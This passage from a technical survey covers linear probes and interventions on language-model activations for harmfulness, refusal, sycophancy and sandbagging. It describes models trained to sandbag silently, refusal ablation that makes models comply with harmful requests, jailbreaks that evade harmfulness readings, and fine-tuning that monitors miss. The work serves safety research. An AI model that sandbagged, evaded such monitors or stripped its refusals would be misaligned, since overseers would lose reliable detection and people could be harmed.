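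*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) used 100 labelled examples per class to find a direction for harmful intent that carried over to three held-out benchmarks in 12 models. The more vocabulary the benchmarks share, the weaker the evidence that the direction captures anything beyond vocabulary, so a direct comparison with the text is needed.

### Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier

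The simplest check is to train a classifier on the words alone, using the same division into training and test examples. The usual choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF scores, which count how often a word occurs in a prompt and give more weight to rare words. In its basic form, the score of a word that occurs *c* times in a prompt, and in *n* of the *N* prompts in the collection, is

*c* · log(*N*/*n*).

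In a collection of 1,000 prompts, a word that appears in 900 of them gets a weight of 0.11 per occurrence, and one that appears in five gets 5.3.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only insofar as it beats the strongest text-based baseline. The margin varies widely. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that a text classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probe on a Gemma model and within 0.03 to 0.08 on a Llama model. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports 0.97 for a probe and 0.83 for a text classifier based on word counts, which handle phrases like "not bad" poorly.

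A weak baseline makes the probe look better than it is. In the same paper, the text classifier for toxicity scored 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000, so a fair comparison needs to give the classifier at least as many labels as the probe. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses four baselines. Two count sequences of letters or words, and a third uses surface statistics such as length and punctuation. The fourth is a probe on the average of the input embeddings, before the network has processed them.

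Choosing the best of several dozen layers gives the probe an unfair advantage if the choice uses the test data. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer within the training data. Detecting a small margin also requires a large test set. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) suggests collecting enough data that the error in each result is at most half the difference between the two results. If a probe scores 90% and the text classifier 84%, each score has to be accurate to within 3 points. With 100 test examples, the standard error of the 90% score is already 3 points, so the comparison needs several times as many examples.

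A probe that outperforms the text classifier has found something in the activations that the classifier could not extract from the words. This might still be topic or tone rather than the intended property. Since the activations are computed from the text, a sufficiently good text classifier could match any probe on the prompt, so the probe's advantage shows only that the model has made the information easier to use.

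The comparison with a text classifier works differently for degradation, because the classifier reads only the text and so gives an unchanged prompt the same score before and after a model update. If a probe's score for that prompt changes, the change must come from the model, although it may be representational drift rather than a decline.

### Prompts that share their alarming words

Ordinary test sets don't show which cues a probe uses, so researchers also write prompts in which the obvious words suggest the wrong class or appear in both classes. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 contrasting unsafe ones, and "kill" appears in both sets. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes beat a text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest but by as little as 0.03 on other prompts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used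 probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a query requires, and tested them on 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the stronger text classifiers.

Tests that remove telltale words from existing prompts are harder to interpret. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that doing so lowered the AUROC of malicious-intent probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had lost its signal would score about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means the probe scores the harmless prompt higher in more than 90% of harmless-harmful pairs, so reversing its scores would raise the AUROC above 0.90. The result shows that the probes depend strongly on vocabulary, but not that the remaining activations carry no information about intent. The paper also proposes training probes on pairs of prompts with shared vocabulary, which improved results in a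 small pilot study.

A probe's readings can reflect a prompt's format as easily as its vocabulary. Several probe studies had reported that models internally distinguish tests from real use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied the format and genre of prompts separately and found that such probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout of benchmark questions and failed on free-form prompts of either genre.

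If a probe can tell paired safe and unsafe prompts apart, it isn't relying only on the cues that the pairs hold constant. A probe that passes on XSTest isn't just detecting the word "kill", but it may be detecting some other difference between the safe and unsafe prompts that nobody controlled for.

### Families of prompts the probe has not seen

Many datasets contain dozens of variants of the same template. A random split divides these variants between the training and test sets, so the probe can succeed by recognising the template. Keeping all variants of a template in the same set avoids this. *Represented but misread* holds out entire source groups, and *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses 13 benchmarks of harmful requests, jailbreaks and planted instructions, leaving each out of training in turn.

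A good result on the held-out families supports using the probe on new kinds of prompts that differ from the training data about as much as those families do. The probes in *False Sense of Security* failed to generalize this way. A good result can still mislead if all the harmless examples come from one source. *Prompted to Discriminate* scores every benchmark's malicious prompts against the same pool of harmless ones. This makes the results comparable, but any quirk of that pool could raise the probe's scores on all 13 benchmarks.

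### Shuffled labels

To find errors in the procedure, researchers shuffle the labels at random and repeat the whole experiment. The probe's AUROC on held-out examples should then be about 0.5. A clearly higher figure means information is leaking from the test set, for instance through duplicate prompts that still share a label after the shuffle.

Shuffling labels within groups tests how much of a probe's accuracy could come from detecting the group a prompt belongs to. Suppose half the prompts come from a forum where 90% are harmful and half from a textbook where 10% are. Shuffling the labels separately within each source keeps those shares, so a probe that detects only the source still scores 90%. If the probe trained on the real labels scores 92%, only the extra two points can be attributed to detecting harmfulness.

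*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both this method and an adapted control task. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers copy it into an attempt to answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and subtracted the resulting AUROC from the AUROC with the real labels. The difference was positive for all 50 probes and averaged 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

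A probe that beats the same probe trained on shuffled labels has found an association between the activations and the labels, beyond whatever the shuffling preserved. That association could still come from wording, because shuffling also breaks the link between trigger words and labels. A probe that detects only the word "bomb" would pass this test if the prompts containing it were labeled harmful.

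### Models that don't mention the behaviour

For some properties, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the most informative text is the model's own instructions or reasoning. Sandbagging looks like lost competence from the outside, so a probe that could distinguish the two would be valuable for detecting degradation.

A post on an internet forum reported that linear probes could detect sandbagging with 90% to 96% accuracy in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The experiment used 32 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model not to appear too capable and then asked a question, and the other presented the same question as coming from curiosity. The labels therefore recorded whether the model had received the instruction to appear less capable. In a later part of the experiment, Gemma sandbagged only 40% of the time, yet the probe told its two kinds of prompt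 apart with 90% accuracy. This suggests that the probe detected the instruction rather than the underperformance. The experimenter estimated about a 30% chance that the method would work on sandbagging learned through training.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias without such cues. The probes did worse when the researchers removed tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or written reasoning. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. For sandbagging, the AUROC fell from 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation to 0.51 on these models, which is close to chance. For bias, it fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Across the settings, the reduction ranged from 8 to 38 points.

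The forum experiment and the ICML study are compatible because they test different things. When the prompt tells a model to underperform, its activations contain that instruction, and a probe can find it easily. A silent model has learned the behaviour in its weights and gets no such instruction. However, the 0.89 and 0.51 come from differently trained models, not from one model before and after it stopped mentioning the behaviour, so the additional training may account for some of the gap by changing how the models represent sandbagging.

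The same problem can affect probes on models that reason in writing. *Why2Speak*, which studies when a model should act and when it should abstain, compares probes with a classifier that read only the prompt. The probes did modestly better than the classifier before the model reasoned and much better afterwards. The paper takes this as a sign that the model forms its decision while reasoning. But the model had also written out its reasoning by then, and a classifier that could read that text might close much of the gap.

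The strictest of these checks is to test the probe on models that show a behaviour without stating it. A probe that still detects the behaviour has found a trace of it that doesn't depend on an explicit statement. Sandbagging probes would need to pass this check before anyone could use them to tell hidden ability from lost ability, since a model made worse by fine-tuning wouldn't normally state that either. Showing that the trace helps produce the behaviour would still require intervening on the activations.

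## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Like a probe, a later layer takes weighted sums of an activation's coordinates, but it has its own weights. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the probe used only the first coordinate, while refusal could depend only on the second. Moving a prompt's activation from (1, 1) to (3, 1) would then raise the probe's score without making the model more likely to refuse.

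### Properties that a model encodes without needing them

Networks store information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make verb tense useless for the task, they kept only the roughly 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They trained some models on these pairs and others on the same number of pairs of mixed tense. Then they trained probes to tell past from present in a separate set of sentences.

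The probes did about equally well on both kinds of model. For one recurrent network, an older design that reads a sentence word by word, accuracy was 82.8% when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it had been useful. Guessing would have given 50%. Results for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural differed by less than three points. Memorised words can't explain the probes' accuracy, because the words that carried the property differed between the probes' training and test sentences.

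Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. When the team started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy on tense in the same kind of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the task required tense.

The team's automatic tense labels matched the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so the past-tense set probably included some present-tense sentences. An artificial task avoided this problem. The model had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks.

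These experiments predate chatbots. The models were tiny by current standards, and the probe was a small neural network, not a linear one. The percentages therefore don't carry over to current models, but the same caution applies, because learning to predict text of every kind encourages a large language model to track many properties that it doesn't use in a given answer.

### Removing a direction

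A more direct test is to delete the information and see what changes. To ablate a direction **w**, researchers subtract from each activation **h** the part that lies along **w**:

**h**′ = **h** − ((**w**·**h**)/‖**w**‖²) **w**,

where ‖**w**‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Afterwards **w**·**h**′ = 0, so the probe gives every prompt the same score, *b*. This follows from the arithmetic and is not a finding. The evidence is in what the model does when the remaining layers continue from **h**′.

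Ablating a probe's direction once may leave some of the information in place, because the best direction for detecting a property need not be the best one for removing it. In the diagonal example from the discussion of fitting methods, harmful prompts lay at (3 + *t*, 1 + *t*) and harmless ones at (1 + *t*, 1 + *t*), and the weights (1, −1) separated them perfectly. Ablating that direction moves the harmful prompts to (2 + *t*, 2 + *t*) and leaves the harmless ones where they were. The old probe no longer separates the two groups, but the harmful prompts still lie further along the diagonal on average. If *t* is spread evenly between −2 and 2, a new probe with weights (1, 1) is right 62.5% of the time. Ablating the difference-of-means direction (2, 0) would have removed the distinction completely, because the second coordinate is distributed the same way in both groups.

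In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) repeated the removal to deal with leftover information. They fitted a linear probe, removed the directions it found, and fitted another to what remained, continuing until a new probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well the model, BERT, did its original task of predicting words from their context. BERT, a 2018 transformer from Google, got about 94% of words right before the removal.

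| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Words right after removal | Words right after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
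| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect where phrases began and ended, but deleting that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation (about 0.085) with how much deleting the property hurt performance, although six cases are too few to rule out a correlation.

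The last column controls for the damage that any deletion does. With that control, the parts of speech are the most convincing cases of use, because removing them lowered the score by 28 and 44 points more than removing the same number of random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. Removing them meant deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which destroys nearly everything, and deleting as many random directions was almost as harmful.

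In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy was about 57% before any information was removed, and removing part-of-speech information mainly affected grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners, such as "the", fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Removing phrase boundaries now lowered accuracy by about one point, and they mattered most in the middle layers. "Unused" in the table therefore means only that BERT's predictions no longer depended on the information after the last layer when the word was visible.

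The choice of behaviour to measure also matters. Belinkov contrasts these results with a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations. The adjustment had little effect on the model's predictions in general but improved them on sentences designed to test whether verbs agreed with their subjects. A test of a harmfulness probe should therefore measure refusals of harmful requests, because average performance may not show whether the model uses what the probe reads.

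Elazar and colleagues deleted information about a property from the model and took a small or absent effect as a sign that the property contributed little. Later work has mostly kept the method but weakened that conclusion. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour doesn't establish it, because the model may hold the information in several places or reach the same answer by another route. Researchers now swap information between prompts as well as deleting it.

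### Steering, necessity and sufficiency

Steering adds a direction instead of removing one. Researchers choose a direction **v**, usually from a probe or a difference of means, and a layer at which to apply it. While the model writes its answer, they replace each activation there with

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**.

Researchers then raise the steering strength α in steps and record how often the behaviour occurs, or make α negative to suppress it. If the behaviour becomes steadily more common as α rises, the direction is sufficient to produce it, at least at those strengths. Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary. If the behaviour continues after they remove the direction, the model doesn't depend on it in those cases.

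A direction can affect a model's behavior when added but not when deleted, or when deleted but not when added. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two coordinates is high. Raising the first makes the model refuse a harmless request, but deleting it doesn't stop the model from refusing a harmful request on which both are high, because the second is still high. If the model instead refuses only when both are high, deleting the first stops the refusal, but raising only the first on a harmless request has no effect.

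Induction heads are an example of a component that is necessary but not sufficient. They are parts of a transformer's attention that continue repeated sequences, so that after "A B C A B" the model predicts "C". Barez and colleagues report that removing them from a small model damages its ability to learn from its prompt. But induction heads can't work alone, because they rely on an earlier attention head that passes each token's information to the next position. According to the survey, the sets of components researchers isolate typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and they are rarely small, necessary and sufficient, all three.

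Swapping, or activation patching, tests sufficiency more gently. Researchers record the activation **h**₁ for a prompt that has the property, then run a prompt that lacks it, with activation **h**₂, and replace only the part along **w**:

**h**₂′ = **h**₂ + ((**w**·**h**₁ − **w**·**h**₂)/‖**w**‖²) **w**.

The second prompt now has the first one's probe score, and everything perpendicular to **w** is unchanged. A common measure is the share of the gap in behaviour that the swap closes. Suppose the model refuses 5% of the harmless prompts and 85% of the harmful ones. If the swap raises refusals of the harmless prompts to 65%, it closes three quarters of the gap.

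### A necessity check for safety probes

Safety researchers have often relied on only the first half of this evidence. They extract a direction, then show that it detects the behaviour and that steering along it changes the behaviour. In 2026, an independent researcher posted an experiment on an internet forum that added ablation as a third test and compared directions from logistic regression with directions from differences of means, for both refusal and sycophancy.

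Steering worked in every case, but ablation was unreliable with both methods of finding a direction. Removing the difference-of-means direction reduced both refusal and sycophancy in Llama 3, but in Gemma 2, removing the one for refusal made refusal 3 percentage points more common. Removing the logistic-regression direction worked for refusal in both models but failed for sycophancy in Llama 3. In a Mistral model, it failed at three of four checkpoints, and removing the difference-of-means direction failed too.

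The proposed explanation is that a difference of means can mix the direction the model uses with another feature that differs between the two sets of examples, such as formality. Suppose the model uses only the first coordinate, but the two sets differ three times as much in the second coordinate as in the first, so the difference of means is **w** = (1, 3). Ablating **w** from an activation of (1, 0) leaves (0.9, −0.3), which removes the probe's signal but keeps 90% of the component the model uses.

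To detect this, the researcher found the direction along which examples vary most within each group, removed it, and calculated the difference of means again. The cosine between the old and new directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was 0.54 for Gemma 2, where ablating the new direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points. For Llama 3 it was at least 0.92, and the correction was unnecessary or slightly harmful. The researcher suggests keeping the original direction if the cosine is at least 0.80 and using the corrected one otherwise. The next step is to ablate the chosen direction and raise an alarm unless the 95% confidence interval for the change in behaviour lies entirely on the expected side of zero. With 100 prompts in each condition and a behaviour rate near 50%, that interval extends about 14 points either way, so a 17-point fall would pass but a 3-point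 change would not.

The rule gave the right verdict in all 22 cases, finding a working direction in 17 and raising an alarm in the other five. However, the researcher chose the 0.80 threshold using the same cases, which weakens this evidence. The researcher was least confident that the threshold would carry over to other behaviours, and noted that two behaviours in four model families are too few to predict how a new family will behave. The post also reports an AUROC of at least 0.91 for every probe but lists 0.49 for a difference-of-means probe on Mistral. If the lower figure is correct, that probe failed at detection.

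Even if a direction passes the test in one version of a model, it may not have the same causal effect in a later version. Anthropic reported in 2026, in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, that the causal effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training.

### Objections to causal tests

Deleting a direction can remove information beyond the property it is named for. If the harmful examples are mostly about violence, ablating the "harmfulness" direction may also remove information about the topic, and a fall in refusals could come from either loss. Removing random directions doesn't control for this. Elazar and colleagues controlled for it by giving BERT the correct labels back as extra input and retraining its output stage. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97%, about what the same retraining achieved when nothing had been deleted.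 For grammatical relations it reached only 74%, so the deletion must have removed other information too. A simpler precaution is to measure unrelated behaviours as well, because an ablation that lowers refusals and also ruins the model's arithmetic is poor evidence about refusal.

Interventions can also produce activations that no text would cause. Strong steering is the most obvious case, since a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output somehow. Ablation can do it too. Suppose harmful prompts average 52 along a direction and harmless ones 50. Setting both to zero moves them at least 25 times as far as the difference between them, and the model's reaction may have nothing to do with harmfulness. Replacing the value with the harmless average would be a fairer test. Swapping keeps the value along **w** within its usual range, but its combination with the rest of the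 activation may still be unusual. Barez and colleagues describe this problem for Patchscopes, a technique that inserts an activation into a different prompt so that the model can put its content into words. The insertion can distort that content.

The opposite error is also possible: a direction the model normally uses can fail a necessity test at one layer because the rest of the network compensates. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on subsequent layers lost only 6 to 13 points because those layers had largely rebuilt the information. Removing it from the upper layers caused a loss of 17 to 46 points. Deleting a direction at every layer to prevent this repair increases the risk of damaging other information the model uses.

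These errors bias results in different directions, so no single intervention is enough to establish whether a model uses a property. The evidence that it does is much stronger if the effect is specific to the expected behaviour, is clearly larger than the effect of intervening on random directions, and appears both when researchers delete the property's value and when they replace it with another realistic one.

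### When a pattern counts as a representation

Philosophers have proposed criteria for when a pattern inside a network represents something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses an influential set that Harding proposed in 2023. Under her criteria, the pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

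Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the first two, information and use, by their causal relation to the pattern. Information concerns the circumstances that cause the pattern, while use concerns the processing and behaviour that the pattern causes. He thinks information accounts work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use accounts often leave it unclear which of several things a state represents. Many theories now appeal to both information and use.

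The third condition is disputed. Harding includes it because correct representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. *Representation in large language models* replies that neither explains anything on its own, so the condition doesn't help determine whether something is a representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own account of belief, and Chalmers regards it as a test that a theory of representation should pass. The dispute depends partly on what "information" means. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. A probe measures a looser statistical association, which allows for exceptions.

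A probe alone can show only that a pattern of activations carries information, not that the model uses it. Chalmers cites an intervention that showed that a network does use such information. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network to play the board game Othello, and a probe could read from its activations whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe read "white" instead of "black", the network made moves that fit the altered board, which shows that it used this information to choose them.

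The same experiment suggests how researchers could show that a model misrepresents a prompt. If a probe labels a harmful prompt harmless, the mistake may be the probe's and not the model's. To attribute it to the model, researchers have to show that the model acts on the pattern the probe reads, for instance that it complies with the request but refuses once they correct that pattern.

A degraded model may fail to represent harmfulness, or it may represent harmfulness without using it, and both faults can produce the same behavior. For example, a model that complies with a request for malware after fine-tuning may represent the request as harmless. Correcting its activations along the harmfulness direction should then restore the refusal. The model may instead still represent the request as harmful, but in a pattern that no longer influences its answer. In that case, the activation along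 the harmfulness direction already has its usual value, and the fault lies later in the computation.

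## What probes have found about harmfulness and refusal

### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a chatbot's activations mediates its refusals. They found the direction by comparing activations for harmful and harmless requests. To test whether it was necessary for refusal, they removed it, and models complied with harmful requests while keeping their other abilities largely intact. Adding the direction was sufficient to make models refuse even harmless requests.

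Refusal may have more than one direction. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies that describe refusal as multi-dimensional, including one by Wollschläger and colleagues on "concept cones", which cover a range of directions.

It was also unclear whether the direction represented refusal or harmfulness. Chatbots refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so comparing the two groups mixes the harm in a request with the model's response to it. To separate them, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

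### Two token positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such mistakes to study Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. Chat software wraps each user message in a template that ends with a few special tokens. The team read activations at the last token of the message and at the last token of the template. At both points, the model has processed the whole request.

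Removing the template's closing tokens lowered the three models' refusal rates on the harmful requests in AdvBench from 100%, 96% and 98% to 85%, 59% and 81%, respectively. This suggests that part of the refusal signal forms only at the end of the template.

The team then calculated two average activations at each layer and position, **μ**₁ for harmful requests that the model refused and **μ**₂ for harmless requests that it answered. They scored a new activation **h** by which average it resembled more, using the cosine of the angle between them:

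*s*(**h**) = cos(**h**, **μ**₁) − cos(**h**, **μ**₂).

A positive score groups the request with the refused harmful ones. Harm and refusal go together in both averages, so only the model's mistakes show which one the score reflects. In one such mistake, Llama 3 refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a question about a trading strategy.

At the last token of the message, the model's mistakes grouped, on average, by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered still scored as harmful, and harmless requests that it refused still scored as harmless. At the last token of the template, the mistakes grouped instead by whether the model refused, although in Llama 2 only in the later layers. The team also tested neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the message gave the harmfulness pattern in all three models.

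The score is less reliable for individual requests than for averages. Zhao and colleagues also used the score at the end of the message, averaged over all layers, to classify requests, with a threshold of zero. It recognised 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had answered, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. At least by this measure, more than 40% of the harmful requests that the two newer models answered were also represented internally as harmless. For harmless requests that the models had refused, the score was correct 100% of the time for Llama 2, 79% for Llama 3 and 92% for Qwen2.

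Successful jailbreaks varied in the same way. The score still marked at least 91% of the prompts as harmful when attackers had added a string of optimised gibberish to a request, but 42% to 75% when they had reworded the request persuasively. Some jailbreaks seem to suppress refusal and leave the harmfulness reading in place, while persuasion often changes that reading too.

The classifier also did poorly on unfamiliar data. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations, it detected about a third of the unsafe messages with Llama 3 and Qwen2. With Llama 2 it detected 73%, but labeled only 35% of the safe messages as safe. Its averages came from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and adding 50 examples of the relevant kind greatly improved its performance on another test set.

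### A question that reverses the answer

To test whether the two positions hold different concepts, Zhao and colleagues computed a direction at each. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the message. The refusal direction is the difference between the mean activations for refused and answered requests at the last token of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was about 0.1. Two random directions in that model's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the harmfulness and refusal directions are related, but only weakly.

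Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, and the refusal direction caused them 100% of the time. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Since both directions can cause refusals, this experiment can't distinguish them.

The team therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reversed the usual pattern, in which the model answers harmless requests with agreeable words and harmful ones with negative words.

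| Direction added to a harmless request | Effect on an ordinary request | Effect on the answer to the harm question |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model answers | "No" |
| Harmfulness | More refusals | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Refusal | More refusals, usually stronger | Mostly stays at "No" |

For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction shifted the answer from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. The harmfulness direction makes the model refuse in one task and say "Certainly" in the other, so it can't merely push the model toward negative wording. These results are much stronger evidence than the grouping of activations, because they show that the direction affects the model's judgement as well as its refusals.

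The evidence about the refusal direction is less clear. Subtracting it from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", which would count as a changed judgement on a literal reading of the test. The team attributes this to surface wording, which is plausible but makes the test harder to interpret. The researchers also applied the two directions differently. They applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the harm question, but applied the refusal direction to every token because it otherwise had almost no effect. For Qwen2 and Llama 3, they reported the test with differently worded questions because the models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request.

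### Fine-tuning that leaves the judgement in place

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data. Yet their harmfulness scores for these requests hardly changed at the last token of the message, even as the number of training examples grew. A monitor that reads only harmfulness would therefore miss this loss of safety.

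Fine-tuning also left the refusal direction largely intact. The team recomputed it in the fine-tuned models, at the last token of the template, by comparing harmless requests with harmful ones that the models now answered. Adding the new direction to harmless requests still caused refusals, though slightly fewer after fine-tuning on more examples. This is somewhat at odds with the claim that the last position reflects refusal and not harmfulness, because the fine-tuned models answered both groups. Perhaps a refusal signal remained there but had become too weak to make the models refuse.

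The experiment tested one narrow kind of fine-tuning on at most 400 examples, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Longer training, or training that changes what a model counts as harmful, might well alter the harmfulness reading. The team presents its work as proof that harmfulness can be separate from refusal, and leaves open whether this holds in larger models.

### Whether safety is one direction

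Researchers disagree about whether a single direction separates safe from unsafe text, partly because they use different criteria. They might require the direction to work within one subject, across all subjects, or for both detection and steering.

The claim for one direction appears in the title of a conference paper from March 2026. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, tested eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. They chose a layer with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which two groups lie far apart relative to the spread within each. If **μ**₁ and **μ**₀ are the averages for unsafe and safe prompts and *S* measures the spread within the groups, this direction is proportional to

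*S*⁻¹(**μ**₁ − **μ**₀).

They then fitted an ordinary linear probe at that layer, using 500 labelled prompts per subject or 200 per language. The results are F1 scores, defined as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of alarms that are correct and *R* is the recall. For Llama 3.2 3B, F1 was 0.99 on finance prompts, 0.79 to 0.83 on social media, and about 0.75 on ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit hate speech. In languages other than English, it ranged from about 0.75 to 0.84.

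However, the team fitted a separate direction for each subject and each language. The results support using one direction within a subject, which is often enough, but they don't show that all subjects share one. The researchers would have had to apply one subject's probe to another, such as the finance probe to hate speech, to test for a shared direction. They acknowledge that no single direction fully captures subtle harm.

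The paper's causal test also shows less than the paper claims. The paper subtracts the probe's direction from the activations of unsafe prompts, runs the same probe on the altered activations, and counts how many it classifies as safe. As with ablation, this subtraction necessarily lowers the probe's score, so the result is not evidence about what the language model does with the direction. Subtracting a random direction has little effect on the score because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the probe's.

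Shah and colleagues started from the opposite assumption, that harmfulness has many parts. They trained separate probes for 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate, in Llama 3.1 8B. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that best account for a set of vectors, to see how many dimensions the 55 probe directions needed. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values in decreasing order, the effective rank is the smallest *K* for which

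(σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ.

With τ = 0.95, *K* was 1 in every layer except the second to last, meaning that in those layers a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of all 55 directions.

The result may be due in large part to how the team built the probes. Each probe separated ten harmful prompts from ten everyday Alpaca instructions, so all 55 directions include anything that distinguishes the harmful collection as a whole from Alpaca, including style. Suppose each direction combines a shared component of length 5 with its own component of length 1, and all the components are perpendicular to each other. The shared component then accounts for 25/26, or about 96%, of the squared length, so the effective rank is 1 even though each kind of harm has its own direction. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on familiar data but 65% on HarmBench and school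 mathematics problems. Words that scored highly for employment scams included "say", "top" and "stopped".

When the researchers removed each probe's direction and trained again, the new probes were also highly accurate, so the first removal had left some information about each kind of harm. Removing the entire set of directions from the model raised its share of safe answers on 100 jailbreak prompts from 89% to 91%, a change well within chance, so the model doesn't seem to need these directions to respond safely.

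Zhao and colleagues used the same collection of categorised harmful questions and found more variety. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. If all the harmfulness directions had equal length and pairwise cosines of 0.6, the dominant direction would account for only a little over 60% of their total squared length. Steering also depended on the category. For prompts about hate and violence, subtracting that category's own direction changed the answer to the harm question every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed it for only 32% of these prompts, and subtracting the average direction across all categories changed it for 52%.

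Steering also gives some reason to doubt that the two teams' harmfulness directions are the same. Subtracting the dominant direction made Shah and colleagues' model give safer answers and cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 94% to 50%. If the subtraction had made requests seem harmless to the model, as in the harm-question experiment, one would expect the model to comply more. The two directions may affect different things, such as the content of the answer and the model's judgement of the request.

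A single direction at one layer gives most of the ranking accuracy available from all layers. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) trained safety probes on nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, using a mixture of seven benchmarks. The best single-layer probe had an average AUROC of 0.941, and combining measurements from all layers raised it to 0.955. On the three hardest benchmarks, the single-layer probe fell to 0.868 and the best combined probe to 0.886. The extra layers help more at strict thresholds, raising recall by 6.4 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 5%.

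Together, the experiments suggest that a model's representations of different kinds of harm share a strong component but also differ in important ways. A probe trained on a mixture of harms can detect the shared component, but it may miss a change that affects only how the model represents one kind, such as privacy violations.

### Danger or register

According to an argument posted on an internet forum, the refusal direction tracks whether text is a command, such as "Write a tutorial", or a plain statement of fact, rather than whether it is dangerous.

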